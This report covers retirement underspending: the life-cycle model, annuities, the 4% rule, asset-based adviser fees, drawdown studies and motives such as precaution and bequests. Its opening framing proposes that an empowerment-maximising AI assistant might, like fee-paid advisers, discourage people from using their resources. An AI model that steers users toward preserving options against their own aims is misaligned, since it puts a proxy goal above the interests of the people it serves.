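# Retirement underspending and asset-based financial advice as a precedent for accumulation bias

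## What retirees are expected to spend, and how their advisers are paid

Retirement underspending means spending less in retirement than would best serve the retiree's own aims, including gifts and bequests. In the standard economic theory, people save while they work and then spend the savings, a phase called drawdown or decumulation. Economists came to study underspending because many American retirees spend far more slowly than the theory predicts. Many also pay an adviser an asset-based fee, which is a set percentage, each year, of the assets under the adviser's management, so the adviser's income depends on the savings that remain.

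Together these two facts suggest more generally that a helper scored on how much a person holds may discourage the person from using it. This tendency is accumulation bias when it goes beyond what serves the person. The two facts do not establish the general claim, because retirees who have never met an adviser may be just as slow to spend, and some people who spend slowly are doing what they want.

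Some AI researchers have proposed that an assistant should aim to keep a person's options or power high. The formal version of this goal is called empowerment. Savings give a person options, and spending uses them up. The record of advisers who earn more when clients hold more assets may therefore give some indication of whether such an assistant would favor keeping options over using them.

### The life-cycle model

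The theory behind the prediction is the life-cycle model, which Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg set out in two essays written between 1952 and 1954. Earlier economists had mostly tied saving to current income and attributed large fortunes to inheritance. Modigliani and Brumberg started from a person's lifetime resources. If people prefer a steady standard of living, their consumption in a given year depends on those resources and hardly at all on that year's pay. They therefore save part of their pay while working and draw on those savings afterwards.

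*Life Cycle, Individual Thrift and the Wealth of Nations*, Modigliani's Nobel lecture of December 1985, describes a "stripped down" version of the life-cycle model with four assumptions: income is constant until retirement and zero afterward, savings earn no interest, consumption is constant, and people leave no bequests. Under these assumptions, someone who works for 40 years and then lives for another 10 spends 80% of their income while working and saves the other 20%. At retirement they have saved eight years' income, which is exactly enough for ten years of spending at the same level. A graph of their wealth against age is a hump that peaks at retirement and falls to zero at death.

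Nobody's life looks like this, but the model keeps its basic shape when interest, children and uneven earnings are added. It fits less well in retirement, when it predicts that people will spend down their wealth. Modigliani conceded in 1985 that the wealth of the old falls more slowly than a model with a known date of death implies. *Asset Decumulation Over Retirement and the Role of Guaranteed Income Streams* (2026), from EBRI, a US research institute on employee benefits, reports that median assets outside the home fell by only 30% to 43% over two decades of retirement, depending on how much households had at the start.

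### A million dollars and 25 years

Once savings earn a return, the arithmetic needs one formula. Suppose a retiree has savings W, earns a real return r (the return after inflation) and knows that she will live exactly T more years. The level amount C that she can withdraw at the end of each year is

C = W × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

With $1,000,000, a 2% real return and 25 years, C is about $51,200. In the first year the savings earn $20,000 and she withdraws $51,200, so the balance falls by $31,200. It falls a little faster each year after that, since a smaller balance earns less. She has about $581,000 left after 12 years and nothing after 25, as the life-cycle model recommends.

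Now suppose she withdraws only the return, $20,000 a year, and leaves the million untouched until she dies. Over the 25 years she spends $500,000, compared with about $1.28 million under the first plan.

She has not underspent if she meant the million for her children or a charity. But if she had nobody in mind and would have liked to travel or heat the house properly, she went without $31,200 a year for no purpose of her own. Her account statements would look the same either way, so even strong evidence of slow drawdown does not by itself prove underspending.

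### When the retiree does not know how long she will live

That example assumes the retiree knows she will live for 25 years, but a real retiree might live for 10 or 35. If she plans for 35, the formula gives her about $40,000 a year instead of $51,200. If she then dies after 25 years, she leaves around $359,000 that she did not intend to leave. If she plans for 25 and lives for 35, she spends her last decade on Social Security (the US state pension) and whatever other income she has.

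An uncertain lifespan gives a retiree a reason to spend early, since she may die before she can enjoy the money, and a reason to hold back, since she may live for a very long time. For people who would much dislike having little to spend in old age, the second reason usually outweighs the first. Modigliani cited 1981 calculations by the economist James Davies in which uncertainty about the length of life reduced spending more and more with age. Davies thought that, on plausible assumptions, this uncertainty could be the main element in a full explanation of why retirees draw down their savings slowly. Some of the money that retirees leave behind is therefore the unused part of a reserve, rather than a gift or a mistake.

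Insurance can in principle do the same job more cheaply. An annuity is a contract that turns a lump sum into an income, usually for life. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, showed that people who meet certain strict conditions should put all their savings into annuities. Davidoff, Brown and Diamond (2005), in *Annuities and Individual Welfare*, list the conditions: these people wish to leave nothing at death, are uncertain only about when they will die, can buy annuities at an actuarially fair price (one with no margin for the insurer's costs or profit), and have preferences of a particular mathematical form.

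A one-year bond that returns 2% pays $1.02 per dollar whether or not the buyer survives the year, while a one-year annuity pays only the buyers who survive. An insurer that takes $1 from each of 100 annuity buyers and invests it in the bond has $102 at the end of the year. If 2 of the buyers die, it can pay each of the other 98 about $1.04. At an age when 10 in 100 die, the payment rises to about $1.13. A buyer who places no value on money after her death does better with the annuity if she lives and loses nothing she cares about if she dies.

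Davidoff and colleagues used this comparison to show that Yaari's result holds under weaker assumptions. The annuity's price can be unfair, as long as the annuity pays survivors more than a comparable bond after costs, the buyer wants to leave no bequest, and she can buy income for whatever years and circumstances she will need it in. The last condition often fails. If a retiree might face a large medical bill early on and be unable to sell her annuity or borrow against it, she should annuitize only part of her wealth. Even in simulations set up so that an ordinary annuity would suit the retiree badly, she did best with most of her wealth in one.

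The retiree with $1 million can't predict how long she will live, but an insurer with thousands of customers like her can predict how long they will live on average. If that average is 25 years and the insurer earns 2% after inflation, it could pay each of them roughly $51,200 a year for life, before its own costs. Such an annuity pays about as much as she could spend each year if she knew she would live exactly 25 years, and she can't outlive it. Yet Davidoff and colleagues observe that hardly anyone holds an annuity outside Social Security and traditional employer pensions. Most retirees manage their own savings without knowing how long they will live, so they and their advisers use rules of thumb.

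### The 4% rule

The best-known of these rules dates from 1994, when William Bengen used historical returns on a portfolio of stocks and bonds to find the highest withdrawal rate that would have made the portfolio last 30 years, even in the worst historical case. Others named the result the 4% rule. The retiree withdraws 4% of her savings in the first year, then raises the dollar amount with inflation each year, regardless of market returns. With savings of $1 million, she would withdraw $40,000 a year, adjusted for inflation.

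Bengen designed the rule to keep retirees from running out of money, not to find the spending that serves them best. A withdrawal rate low enough for the worst stretch of history will leave money unspent in better ones, sometimes a lot. If the portfolio earns a steady 4% above inflation, for example, a retiree who follows the rule for 30 years still has her whole million at the end. Protecting a client from running out is a respectable reason to recommend 4% and has nothing to do with fees, which makes the influence of fees harder to detect.

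Later estimates use forecast returns instead of past ones. Morningstar's *The State of Retirement Income* (2025) put the highest safe starting withdrawal rate at 3.9%, excluding Social Security. At that rate, a retiree who spends the same real amount every year has a 90% chance of the money lasting 30 years. Retirees who accept more flexible spending could start at up to 5.7%. On a million dollars, that is up to $18,000 more in the first year, so a good part of the caution in the lower figure comes from keeping real spending constant. The estimate also changes with markets. *Why Starting Safe Withdrawal Rates Are Looking Better for 2027 Retirees* (Arnott, 2026) reports that higher bond yields have helped raise it for the next group of retirees.

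### How advisers earn their money

About a third of American retirees use a professional investment adviser, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Choice of Financial Adviser Can Dramatically Affect Retirement Savings* (2022). InvestmentNews' *RIA industry hits record highs across the board in 2025* (2026) reports that investment advisers managed assets for 61.0 million people of all ages in 2025. Clients often confuse two legally distinct occupations. A registered investment adviser charges for advice and has a fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest. A broker-dealer buys and sells securities for clients, earns most of its income from commissions, and has been subject to a separate best-interest rule since 2020. Many firms register as both.

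Four kinds of payment matter for retirees:

- **Asset-based fees.** The adviser takes a percentage of the market value of the client's portfolio every year, typically between 0.5% and 1% by The Pew Charitable Trusts' account. The rate usually falls as the account grows. InvestmentNews' *Shift toward fee-based models accelerates among independent advisors* gives 1.25% as typical for a client with $100,000, and advisers expected to charge about 0.66% on $10 million by 2026. At 1%, the retiree with a million dollars pays $10,000 in the first year.
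- **Commissions.** The adviser earns money when the client buys or sells a product, such as a mutual fund or an insurance policy.
- **Hourly fees.** The client pays for time, generally for a specific piece of work.
- **Flat fees.** The client pays a set sum for a service, whatever the size of the portfolio. In a survey of 491 advisers in early 2026, which ThinkAdvisor's *Average Financial Planning Retainer Fee Surges 52% in 3 Years* (2026) describes, flat fees stood at $2,926, up from $2,554 in 2023.

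How common each type of fee is depends on what one counts. The Investment Adviser Association's *Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot 2025* (2025), a trade body's annual digest of regulatory filings, gives the share of firms that offer each type. It covers all firms registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including many that work only for pension funds or private funds. The Pew analysis uses older filings but separates out firms with at least some retail clients (roughly, clients who have less than $1 million with the adviser).

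| Type of fee | All SEC-registered firms, 2024 (Investment Adviser Association) | Firms with some retail clients, 2019 (The Pew Charitable Trusts) |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-based | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Flat (fixed) | 45.2% | 64.6% |
| Hourly | 28.9% | 51.9% |
| Commission | 2.0% | 4.7% |

A firm may offer a type of fee without earning most of its income from it. In 2024, only 17.4% of firms charged asset-based fees alone; the most common arrangement added a fixed or hourly fee, often for one-time work such as a financial plan. Still, most of advisers' pay comes from asset-based fees. Research by Kitces, a publisher for financial planners, found that 86% of advisory firms charge mainly through these fees. Cerulli's *More Than 72% of Financial Advisors Are Compensated by Fee-Based Models* (2025), from a firm that studies the industry, looked at revenue and put asset-based fees at 72.4% of advisers'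 compensation and commissions at 23%. Its commission figure is far above the one in the table because the filings cover firms in their role as investment advisers and miss much of what they earn as brokers.

Only 4.7% of advisory firms charged no asset-based fee in 2024, but they served more than a fifth of the industry's clients below the high-net-worth line. They include many large digital advice platforms, which charge a fixed or subscription fee. A retiree with modest savings is therefore more likely to pay a flat fee than the number of firms suggests.

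The Investment Adviser Association says that asset-based fees align advisers' interests with their clients', because an adviser earns more when the client's investments rise and less when they fall. The Pew Charitable Trusts point out that these fees can also lead an adviser to discourage investments outside the portfolio, such as real estate. The fee also falls when a client withdraws money to spend.

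## How fast retirees draw down their savings

Most of what economists know about drawdown in the United States comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a University of Michigan survey that has followed about 20,000 older Americans since 1992. Every two years, interviewers ask people what they own, owe and earn, and a companion mail survey asks what they spend. Studies that reach different figures therefore usually draw on much the same households but cover different years or count different assets.

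### Assets over two decades

EBRI used the interviews from 1992 to 2022 to compare what households had one or two years after retirement with what they had 20 years later, when most were in their mid-80s. It counted all assets except the home, minus debts, and grouped households by how much they had at retirement. PLANADVISER's *DB Income Linked to Slower Drawdowns for Low-, Middle-Asset Retirees* lists the asset cutoffs for each group and the full results for households with and without a defined benefit pension (an employer pension that pays a set income for life).

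| Assets at retirement | Fall in median | Kept at least 80% | Had less than half left | Fall in median, with pension | Fall in median, no pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200,000 | 43% | 37% | 54% | 29% | 89% |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 30% | 48% | 40% | 18% | 57% |
| Over $500,000 | 42% | 42% | 43% | 47% | 10% |

Only 9% to 15% of households in each group ended with between half and 80% of the savings they started with. The rest either kept more than 80% or lost more than half, and about a third of all households had at least as much as when they retired. The medians, at a bit more than half of starting savings, therefore suggest a pattern of slow spending that few households followed.

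A group's median can also fall by a smaller percentage than most of its members' savings. In EBRI's low-asset group, the median fell by 43%, yet more than half the households lost over 50%. Suppose three households start with $20,000, $34,000 and $60,000 and end with $30,000, $4,000 and $19,000. The median drops from $34,000 to $19,000, or 44%, although two of the three households lost more than two-thirds of their money and the third gained. EBRI's low-asset households also began with a median of $34,089, so even a "slow" decline left them with little for a hospital bill or a new roof.

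The often-repeated finding that wealthy retirees barely touch their savings depends partly on when the data end. *Asset Decumulation or Asset Preservation?* (Banerjee 2018), EBRI's earlier study of the same survey, used data up to 2014 and found that the median for households with at least $500,000 had fallen by only 11.8%. The new figure for this group is 42%. Part of the difference comes from following people to older ages, when widowhood and nursing care are more common. But the new data already show falls of 25% to 32% at 17 or 18 years after retirement, so age can't be the whole explanation.

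### With and without a pension

Among households that retired with less than $200,000, those without a pension had almost run out of savings after two decades, while those with one still had most of theirs. Much of this gap opened in the first six years, when median savings fell by 47% without a pension and by 12% with one. In the middle savings group, savings followed a similar path with or without a pension for the first decade and diverged in the second.

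In Banerjee's spending data, the median retired household spent about as much as its income at every age. This suggests that retirees whose pension and Social Security cover the bills can leave their savings alone, while those with small incomes have to dip into them.

In the high-asset group, however, the pattern reversed, with median assets falling by 47% for households with a pension and by only 10% for those without. PLANADVISER reports EBRI's explanation that wealthy households with pensions had built up fewer liquid assets and drew on them more systematically, while those without pensions relied more on their financial wealth. This mostly restates the difference rather than explaining it. Households with pensions also differ from those without in their careers, schooling and health, so none of these gaps measures the effect of a pension alone.

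The question matters for forecasts because pensions are becoming less common. Most households headed by someone born between 1920 and 1940 received pension income, but far fewer baby boomer households do. Brookings' *Strategies to restore lifetime income to retirement plans* estimates that income paid for life, including Social Security, fell from just over half of older Americans' income in the early 2000s to about 43% by 2022.

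In theory, retirees without a pension could draw down their savings faster or more slowly than those with one. They need their savings for everyday spending, which speeds drawdown up, but also to guard against a very long life, which slows it down. Wettstein and Siliciano (2022) tested which effect was larger in *Can We Predict Boomers' Drawdown Behavior from Earlier Cohorts?*, a Boston College brief. They compared households of the same generation with and without a pension, allowing for differences such as education, marital status and home ownership. Of two households that retired with $200,000, the one with a pension had about $28,000 more left at age 70 and $86,000 more at 75. The estimate for age 80 was about the same as for 75, but it was based on only 647 households and was not statistically significant.

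From this, Wettstein and Siliciano roughly projected that boomers without pensions would use up a fifth to a quarter of their savings by 70 and all of them by 85. About half of the people who reach retirement age live past 85. The projection assumes that retirees keep up their early pace of spending, though many spend less as they age. In EBRI's later data, the 89% fall among low-asset households without a pension is close to what the projection implies, but the 10% fall among high-asset households without one is far smaller. So the loss of pensions may cause more people to run out of money without doing much to speed up spending among the rich.

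### Twelve years after 65

In *Asset decumulation in retirement*, a 2025 paper for the TIAA Institute, Bavafa, Mukherjee and Welch followed people who turned 65 between 1995 and 2008 and lived for at least 12 more years. The wealth figures again exclude the home. The median retiree still had about 68% of their age-65 wealth 12 years later, at ages 77 to 79. (The TIAA Institute's web summary mistakenly gives the age as 72.) Nearly 40% had more wealth than at 65.

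The richest quarter kept a median of 71%, the next quarter 67% and the third quarter 55%. The poorest quarter averaged about $3,000 at 65, so had almost nothing to draw down.

Bavafa and colleagues also report "mean" declines of 54%, 76% and 95% for each of the top three quarters, which seem to contradict the medians. These figures come from a regression on a transformation of wealth that behaves much like a logarithm, and people who end up with almost nothing pull an average of logarithms down sharply. If two retirees start with $100,000 each, and one keeps it all while the other falls to $1,000, their combined savings drop by about half, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to $10,000, a drop of 90%. The 95% figure is a sign that some people in that quarter ran out of savings, not that the group's total savings fell by 95%.

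Retirees treated their accounts very differently. Over the 12 years, the median balance fell by:

- about 25% in checking and savings accounts
- about 50% in individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which defer tax until the owner withdraws the money
- nearly 85% in brokerage accounts, which hold stocks and funds outside the retirement system

The large fall in brokerage accounts comes mostly from middle-wealth retirees who had small balances in them. The richest quarter kept nearly half of theirs. IRA balances fell smoothly, in line with the required minimum distribution, the amount that US law makes older savers withdraw each year. A retiree can pay the tax on this withdrawal and move the rest to a bank or brokerage account, so a falling IRA balance doesn't necessarily mean she is spending her savings.

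Retirees who correctly answered three questions about compound interest, inflation and diversification drew down their savings more slowly than the others. Their median wealth fell by 23%, compared with 45% for the others. They were also richer to begin with, but the association persisted after the researchers adjusted for initial wealth and education. This complicates the idea that slow drawdown is a mistake. Either many slow spenders are making an informed choice, or understanding compound interest doesn't help people decide when to stop saving.

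### Spending falls with age

Balances show only what retirees have left. Surveys of spending show that most of them also consume less, after inflation, as they get older.

*Spending Trajectories After Age 65* (2023), a RAND study, estimates that spending falls by about 1.7% a year for single people and 2.4% for couples. After 20 years, a single person would be spending about 29% less and a couple about 38% less. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Whistling Past the Graveyard* (2025), Anqi Chen and Alicia Munnell found a smaller decline of about 0.75% a year, which comes to 14% over 20 years.

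Researchers also disagree about the shape of the decline in spending. David Blanchett, head of retirement research at the insurer Prudential Financial, proposed in 2014 that spending follows a "smile", falling in the middle of retirement and rising near the end as medical costs increase. In *How Spending Evolves in Retirement* (2026), Blanchett found this smile in the average across households but a "smirk" in the median, which falls and never turns up. As Moneywise's *A new theory called the retirement 'smirk' means you can probably spend* explains, a few households with very large medical bills can raise the average without changing the median. Tharp, in *The Retirement Spending Smile Revisited*, repeated the 2014 analysis and found the smile only when comparing different households at different ages. Tharp found no reliable curve when following the same households over time, and suggested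 that planners assume a steady decline of about 1% a year.

The rate at which spending falls affects how much a retiree can spend early on. The earlier retiree with $1 million and 25 years to live could spend a level $51,200 a year. If her spending will fall by 2% a year, she can start at about $63,300 and still finish with nothing. If she starts at $51,200 because her plan assumes level spending, but then cuts back by 2% a year anyway, she dies with about $313,000. She may have lacked nothing in her eighties, but she could have spent about $12,000 more in her first year, and smaller extra amounts in the following years, while she was still fit enough to enjoy them.

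Blanchett's own calculation gives similar proportions. PLANADVISER's *Retirees of All Income Levels Reduce Spending Over Time, per Study* reports that a moderately risk-averse retiree would start by withdrawing 5.2% of savings if they assumed constant spending, 6.2% under the smile and 6.4% under the smirk. Blanchett left out households with extreme changes in spending or unstable marriages, and called health costs "a clear wild card". A higher starting rate could do the most harm in these cases.

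Whether falling spending is good news depends on why people cut back. Blanchett thinks choice is a main reason, since even retirees with money to spare usually reduce their spending. The RAND researchers reached a similar view because spending fell at about the same rate in every wealth group and older people gave away a larger share of their budgets. Chen and Munnell's results fit this view less well. In their data, the healthiest and wealthiest retirees cut spending by only 0.3% a year, which suggests that people with both money and health mostly keep spending as before. A minority of retirees are also clearly not cutting back by choice. *Explanations for the Decline in Spending at Older Ages* reports that close to 20% of people over 80 are not satisfied with their financial situation.

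### What a balance can hide

Even an accurate record of someone's assets does not show how much they spent, because the balance also depends on investment returns. If the retiree with $1 million withdraws her $51,200 a year but earns 5% after inflation instead of 2%, she has about $981,000 after 12 years rather than $581,000. The survey figures would show that she kept 98% of her savings, although she spent exactly the amount the life-cycle model prescribes. Some of the third of households whose wealth held steady or rose may also have been spending freely in a good market. They could still have afforded to spend more, but that is a different problem from refusing to touch their savings.

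Deaths can also distort estimates of drawdown in either direction. Bavafa and colleagues included only people who lived for 12 years after 65. Leaving out those who spent heavily on care before an early death makes drawdown look slower than it was, while leaving out those who died at 70 with their savings nearly intact makes it look faster. Wettstein and Siliciano had a related problem because their method required every household to have positive wealth at each age, which excluded anyone who had run out completely.

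Most researchers exclude housing because retirees rarely sell their homes or borrow against them to pay for daily life. When Bavafa and colleagues included it, the share of wealth that the median retiree kept rose from 68% to nearly 85%. The choice matters even more in a country like Ireland, where a retired couple could spend all their money in the bank and still leave most of their wealth to their children. Over 85% of retired households there own their home with little or no mortgage, and housing made up about two-thirds of all households' net wealth in 2022.

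### Who could afford to spend more

Many retirees don't have enough money to underspend. For each of 425 retired households, Blanchett and Cormier (2021) added guaranteed income, such as Social Security and pensions, to the income that savings could support over a long retirement, and compared the total with the household's spending before retirement. Only 18% had enough to maintain that spending.

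Ten years later, 48% had enough to cover their current spending, mainly because they had cut it. Over the same decade, the median household's financial assets fell by 35% in real terms, considerably faster than in the other studies. However, only 167 households had data for the full ten years. Most of these people were adjusting their spending to what they could afford, so it would be unreasonable to call it underspending, at least in the first decade.

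By contrast, among the minority of households that started with more than enough, 29% were richer after ten years, and 54% could cover their spending by a wider margin. Retirees are also cautious about withdrawals. Kiplinger's *The Average Retirement Withdrawal Rate by Age* reports that among households with at least $100,000 to invest, couples withdraw 2.1% of their savings a year at 65 and single people withdraw 1.9%. That is about half the 3.9% starting rate that Morningstar considers safe. By 80, the rates rise to 3.8% for couples and 4.6% for single people, but an 80-year-old who plans to live to 95 and earns 2% after inflation could withdraw about 7.8%.

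The claim that retirees underspend is therefore plausible for many who have substantial savings, but it describes retirees in general poorly. Even for those with substantial savings, EBRI treats a high balance as a concern only if it reflects "unnecessary underspending" or a similar problem. Blanchett and Cormier point out that these well-funded households are also the most likely to use a financial planner and the most attractive to planners. Slow drawdown and asset-based fees would therefore often occur in the same households even if the fees didn't affect spending.

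## Why retirees keep their savings

Retirees who could afford to spend more may have good reasons not to. Some want a reserve in case they live to 100 or need a nursing home, and some want to leave money to their children. Others save out of habit, or feel they shouldn't touch their savings even when they have no other use in mind for them. Only this last group is clearly underspending, but retirees with any of these motives can have the same balance at 80. Economists have therefore looked for other evidence, such as which insurance retirees buy and how they answer hypothetical questions.

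### Long lives and medical costs

A retiree who saves as a precaution should hold on to her money while the costs she fears are still ahead, and spend it quickly if they arrive. De Nardi, French and Jones (2009), in *Why do the Elderly Save?*, tested this idea by adding medical costs and an uncertain lifespan to the life-cycle model and fitting it to data on single retirees. In simplified form, the retiree in their model chooses each year's spending, c, to solve

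V(a) = max over c of { u(c) + β × [ s × V(a′) + (1 − s) × φ(a′) ] }

Here a is her savings, u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from spending c, and a′ is her savings after the year's income, spending and medical bills. She survives the year with probability s and then values her remaining savings at V(a′), averaged over the health and bills she might face next. If she dies, her heirs get the savings, and φ(a′) is the value she places on leaving them that money. β measures how much she cares about the future compared with the present.

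In the model, the average medical costs that retirees pay themselves rise from $1,100 a year at age 75 to $9,200 at 95. At 95, people in the top fifth by income expect to pay $15,800 a year and those in the bottom fifth $1,700, partly because Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with little money, pays most of poor retirees' medical bills.

In the top income group, median savings fell from $170,000 at age 74 to $130,000 at 84, and De Nardi and colleagues' model reproduced this. When they removed only medical costs from the model, savings fell to $60,000 at 84. By this estimate, medical costs account for $70,000 of the $130,000 these retirees still had at that age. The effect remained large in a version of the model where retirees could choose how much care to buy.

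The rich also respond to the public safety net. A 20% cut in the minimum standard of living that the government guarantees would raise the median savings of 90-year-olds in the top group from $100,000 to $120,000. They rarely need this help, but a long stay in a nursing home could bankrupt even them.

Couples seem to use much of their savings at the end of life. De Nardi, French and Jones (2015) found in *Couples' and Singles' Savings After Retirement* that savings drop sharply when a spouse dies, and that medical bills around the time of death explain a large share of the drop. A couple who look too cautious at 80 may have spent most of their money by the time both have died.

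The effect of medical costs on saving depends heavily on costs at ages that few people reach. An earlier model by Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes found a smaller effect, but it assumed average costs for 100-year-olds that were only about 16% of those in the later data. De Nardi and colleagues also assume that retirees know these costs and plan for them sensibly. Their model shows that well-informed planners could have saved this much, but it doesn't prove that the retirees in the survey planned this way.

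Retirees who fear the cost of a nursing home could insure against it, yet only about 10% of Americans aged 65 and over have long-term care insurance.

### Bequests

Retirees who want to leave a bequest are likely to spend their savings slowly and still have a substantial sum when they die. Most economists treat bequests as a luxury good, so this motive should matter mainly for richer retirees.

Account balances barely help distinguish the bequest motive from precaution, because the same savings, a′, appear in the equation's terms for both surviving and dying. Suppose two women each hold $300,000 at 85, one in case she needs care and the other for her daughter. If both stay healthy, their balances are the same every year, and both leave $300,000. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, found that a model without a bequest motive matched the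 median savings of single retirees about as well as a model with one. De Nardi and colleagues' 2009 estimate of the motive was also very imprecise.

Lockwood separated the two motives by looking at savings and insurance together. A typical long-term care policy bought at 65 cost about $1,200 a year. A good policy would let the woman who holds $300,000 only in case she needs care spend much of that money. The woman with a daughter gains less from insurance, because she is happy for her daughter to inherit whatever she doesn't spend. Both motives therefore predict high savings, but precaution alone predicts that retirees will also buy plenty of insurance, while a bequest motive predicts that they will buy little.

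Retirees have high savings and little insurance. Only 5.6% of Lockwood's sample had a comprehensive policy. The best-fitting model without bequests predicted 15.3%, or 40.1% when Lockwood fitted it to median savings alone. Among the richest quarter, the model without bequests predicted 49.7%, but only 12.5% had a policy. A model with bequests came much closer, predicting 4.3% overall, though a standard statistical test still rejects it at the 5% level.

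Lockwood's explanation doesn't require retirees to plan on leaving money. If a retiree would be somewhat pleased for her children to have what she doesn't use, she gives up less by keeping a large reserve. The explanation can therefore be consistent with surveys in which only about a quarter of retirees say they have a definite wish to leave a bequest.

The argument relies on retirees turning down insurance because they don't need it, but they may instead think the policies are bad. Insurers paid out only about 82 cents in benefits per dollar of premiums, and the most common policy covered $100 a day, about 70% of the average cost of a nursing home. Others may be unable to buy a policy, as researchers estimate that insurers would reject 12% to 23% of 65-year-olds.

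In *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by asking people directly. They gave older, wealthier Americans hypothetical choices, such as how to divide a sum between their own care and a bequest. They then fitted a model to both the answers and the respondents' actual savings. Respondents valued extra money for care more than extra money for heirs.

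The researchers then removed each motive from the model and simulated how much people would leave at death:

| Motives in the model | Average bequest | Median bequest |
|---|---|---|
| Care needs and bequests | $505,000 | $455,000 |
| Care needs only | $336,000 | $158,000 |
| Bequests only | $302,000 | $200,000 |
| Neither | $235,000 | $74,000 |

In this table, "care needs" means the special value people place on spending when they need help with daily activities such as bathing or dressing. Removing care needs lowers the average bequest by $203,000, and removing the bequest motive lowers it by $169,000. Removing both lowers it by $270,000, less than the sum of the two, because each motive strengthens the other. Someone who likes the thought of leaving money gives up less by keeping a large reserve for care. Even with neither motive, people leave $235,000 on average, mainly because they don't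 know when they will die.

Lockwood found a larger role for bequests than Ameriks and colleagues did, and part of the disagreement may come from averaging over very different households. In *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025) estimated a model of both couples and single people. They found that most households save more for medical costs than for bequests, but richer households and couples, who own most of the wealth, save more for bequests.

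None of these models has a term for mistakes, so they can explain slow drawdown only by some sensible motive. A retiree who simply hates to see her balance fall will also keep her savings until she dies and turn down an annuity, which would count as a bequest motive in the models. Kopczuk and Lupton's 2007 finding that even people without children have such a motive may reflect gifts to charity or other relatives, but it may also reflect this dislike of seeing a balance fall.

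### Enjoying money in poor health

Retirees may also spend slowly because money buys less pleasure in poor health. A retiree with bad knees may no longer want to travel, so her savings stop falling. This would fit the decline in spending that Blanchett found even among affluent retirees.

A retiree who expects to enjoy spending less as her health declines should spend more while she is healthy, which would make her savings fall faster in early retirement. Lower enjoyment can explain why an 85-year-old spends little, but not why she also spent little at 67, unless she didn't expect the change.

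The kind of poor health people have in mind also matters. Ameriks and colleagues found that people who need help with daily activities value money highly. They treat the first $37,000 or so of annual spending as a necessity and want a good deal more beyond that. Koijen, Van Nieuwerburgh and Yogo (2016) inferred the opposite from the insurance people hold, but Ameriks and colleagues think this result reflects unattractive insurance. *At Home versus in a Nursing Home*, a survey study, found that extra money is worth more to people who receive care at home than to those in a nursing home.

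This evidence doesn't settle whether bad knees make spending less enjoyable for a retiree, because Ameriks and colleagues assume that people in ordinary poor health, who don't need help with daily activities, enjoy spending as much as healthy people do.

### Thrift and the shrinking balance

Behavioral explanations start with the habits that made people good savers. After 40 years of spending less than they earn, retirees may find it hard to draw down their savings, and may see each withdrawal as a loss. If so, they would resist withdrawals even when they have no large expense to fear and nobody to leave money to.

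In Advisor Perspectives' *Is Underspending a Fiduciary Problem?*, Michael Finke, a professor of wealth management at the American College of Financial Services, describes retirees who told him they were proud to have more money at 75 than at 65. When he suggested that they must want to give it to their children, most said they didn't.

Larger surveys also find that few retirees intend to spend their savings. In a 2023 EBRI survey, only 7% planned to spend down their assets, while 49% wanted to maintain them and 27% wanted to increase them. 401(k) Specialist's *Retirees Prefer Spending Lifetime Income Over Savings* reports another survey in which 46% of 2,516 people aged 45 to 75 said spending their savings made them anxious.

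But anxiety about spending can be a rational precaution. In EBRI's 2020 survey, two-thirds of retirees said they were preserving assets to pay for expenses later in life. A person who wants to keep her balance steady at 67 may be willing to spend it at 87.

Olafsson and Pagel (2024) found that people in Iceland often avoid selling assets after they retire, even though their income drops. Fear of medical bills is unlikely to be the reason, because Iceland has comprehensive public health care. Retirees there may still worry about outliving their savings or want to leave a bequest.

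### Income to spend, savings to keep

Mental accounting is the habit of treating money differently depending on where it comes from or which account it is in. For example, a retiree may freely spend a monthly pension payment but refuse to withdraw the same amount from an investment account. The life-cycle model assumes that people treat all money the same.

Finke tells a story about his mother in InsuranceNewsNet's *Panel debates how to best give retirement clients 'a license to spend'*. After Volkswagen bought back her diesel station wagon, Finke encouraged her to buy the Mercedes she had always wanted. She refused because it would have cost more than her pension brought in, and spending savings felt different to her from spending income.

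The largest study of this pattern is by Blanchett and Finke (2025), in *Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings*. They used the Health and Retirement Study from 2000 to 2018 and included only households with at least $100,000 in financial assets. This gave them 2,500 households and 7,498 observations, since they counted many households more than once. For each age, and separately for single people and couples, they estimated an equation of this form:

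spending = b₁ × lifetime income + b₂ × wages + b₃ × capital income + b₄ × retirement accounts + b₅ × other savings

Lifetime income covers Social Security, pensions and annuities, and capital income covers dividends, interest, rent and business income. Each b is an estimate of how much a household spends out of each dollar from that source.

Households spent about 80% of their lifetime income but only about half of their wages and capital income. The 2% withdrawal rate that Kiplinger reports for 65-year-old couples also comes from this study. Blanchett and Finke describe that rate as about half of what retirees could safely spend. As couples aged, the rate rose faster for tax-deferred accounts than for other savings. Blanchett and Finke attribute this to required minimum distributions, which may make withdrawals feel like income.

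The claim that retirees spend "half" of what they could from savings depends on the 4% benchmark. Blanchett and Finke themselves cite estimates of a suitable withdrawal rate from about 2% to 8%. At 2%, the 65-year-old couples would be spending the right amount, and at 8% they would be spending only a quarter of what they could.

The results for single people are also less striking than the study's text suggests. The text gives their withdrawal rate at 65 as 1.9%, which Kiplinger repeats, but the study's table gives 3.9% for tax-deferred accounts and 3.2% for other savings. Blanchett and Finke's benchmark for a single 65-year-old is 5%, so single people were spending between 65% and 78% of it.

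Several features of the method could exaggerate the gap between income and savings, or create part of it:

- The equation leaves out taxes. Money that goes to the government counts as unspent, and taxes take different shares of wages, Social Security and withdrawals.
- It does not adjust for health or education, which affect both spending and the kind of wealth a household has.
- The estimates for individual ages jump around. For single people, the estimated share of lifetime income spent was 90% at 66 and 27% at 69, so only the general pattern is informative.

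Mental accounting also doesn't fully explain two of the results. If retirees spent whatever arrived as income, they should readily spend dividends and interest, yet households spent only about half of their capital income. Unlike that income, Social Security and pensions are secure and last for life.

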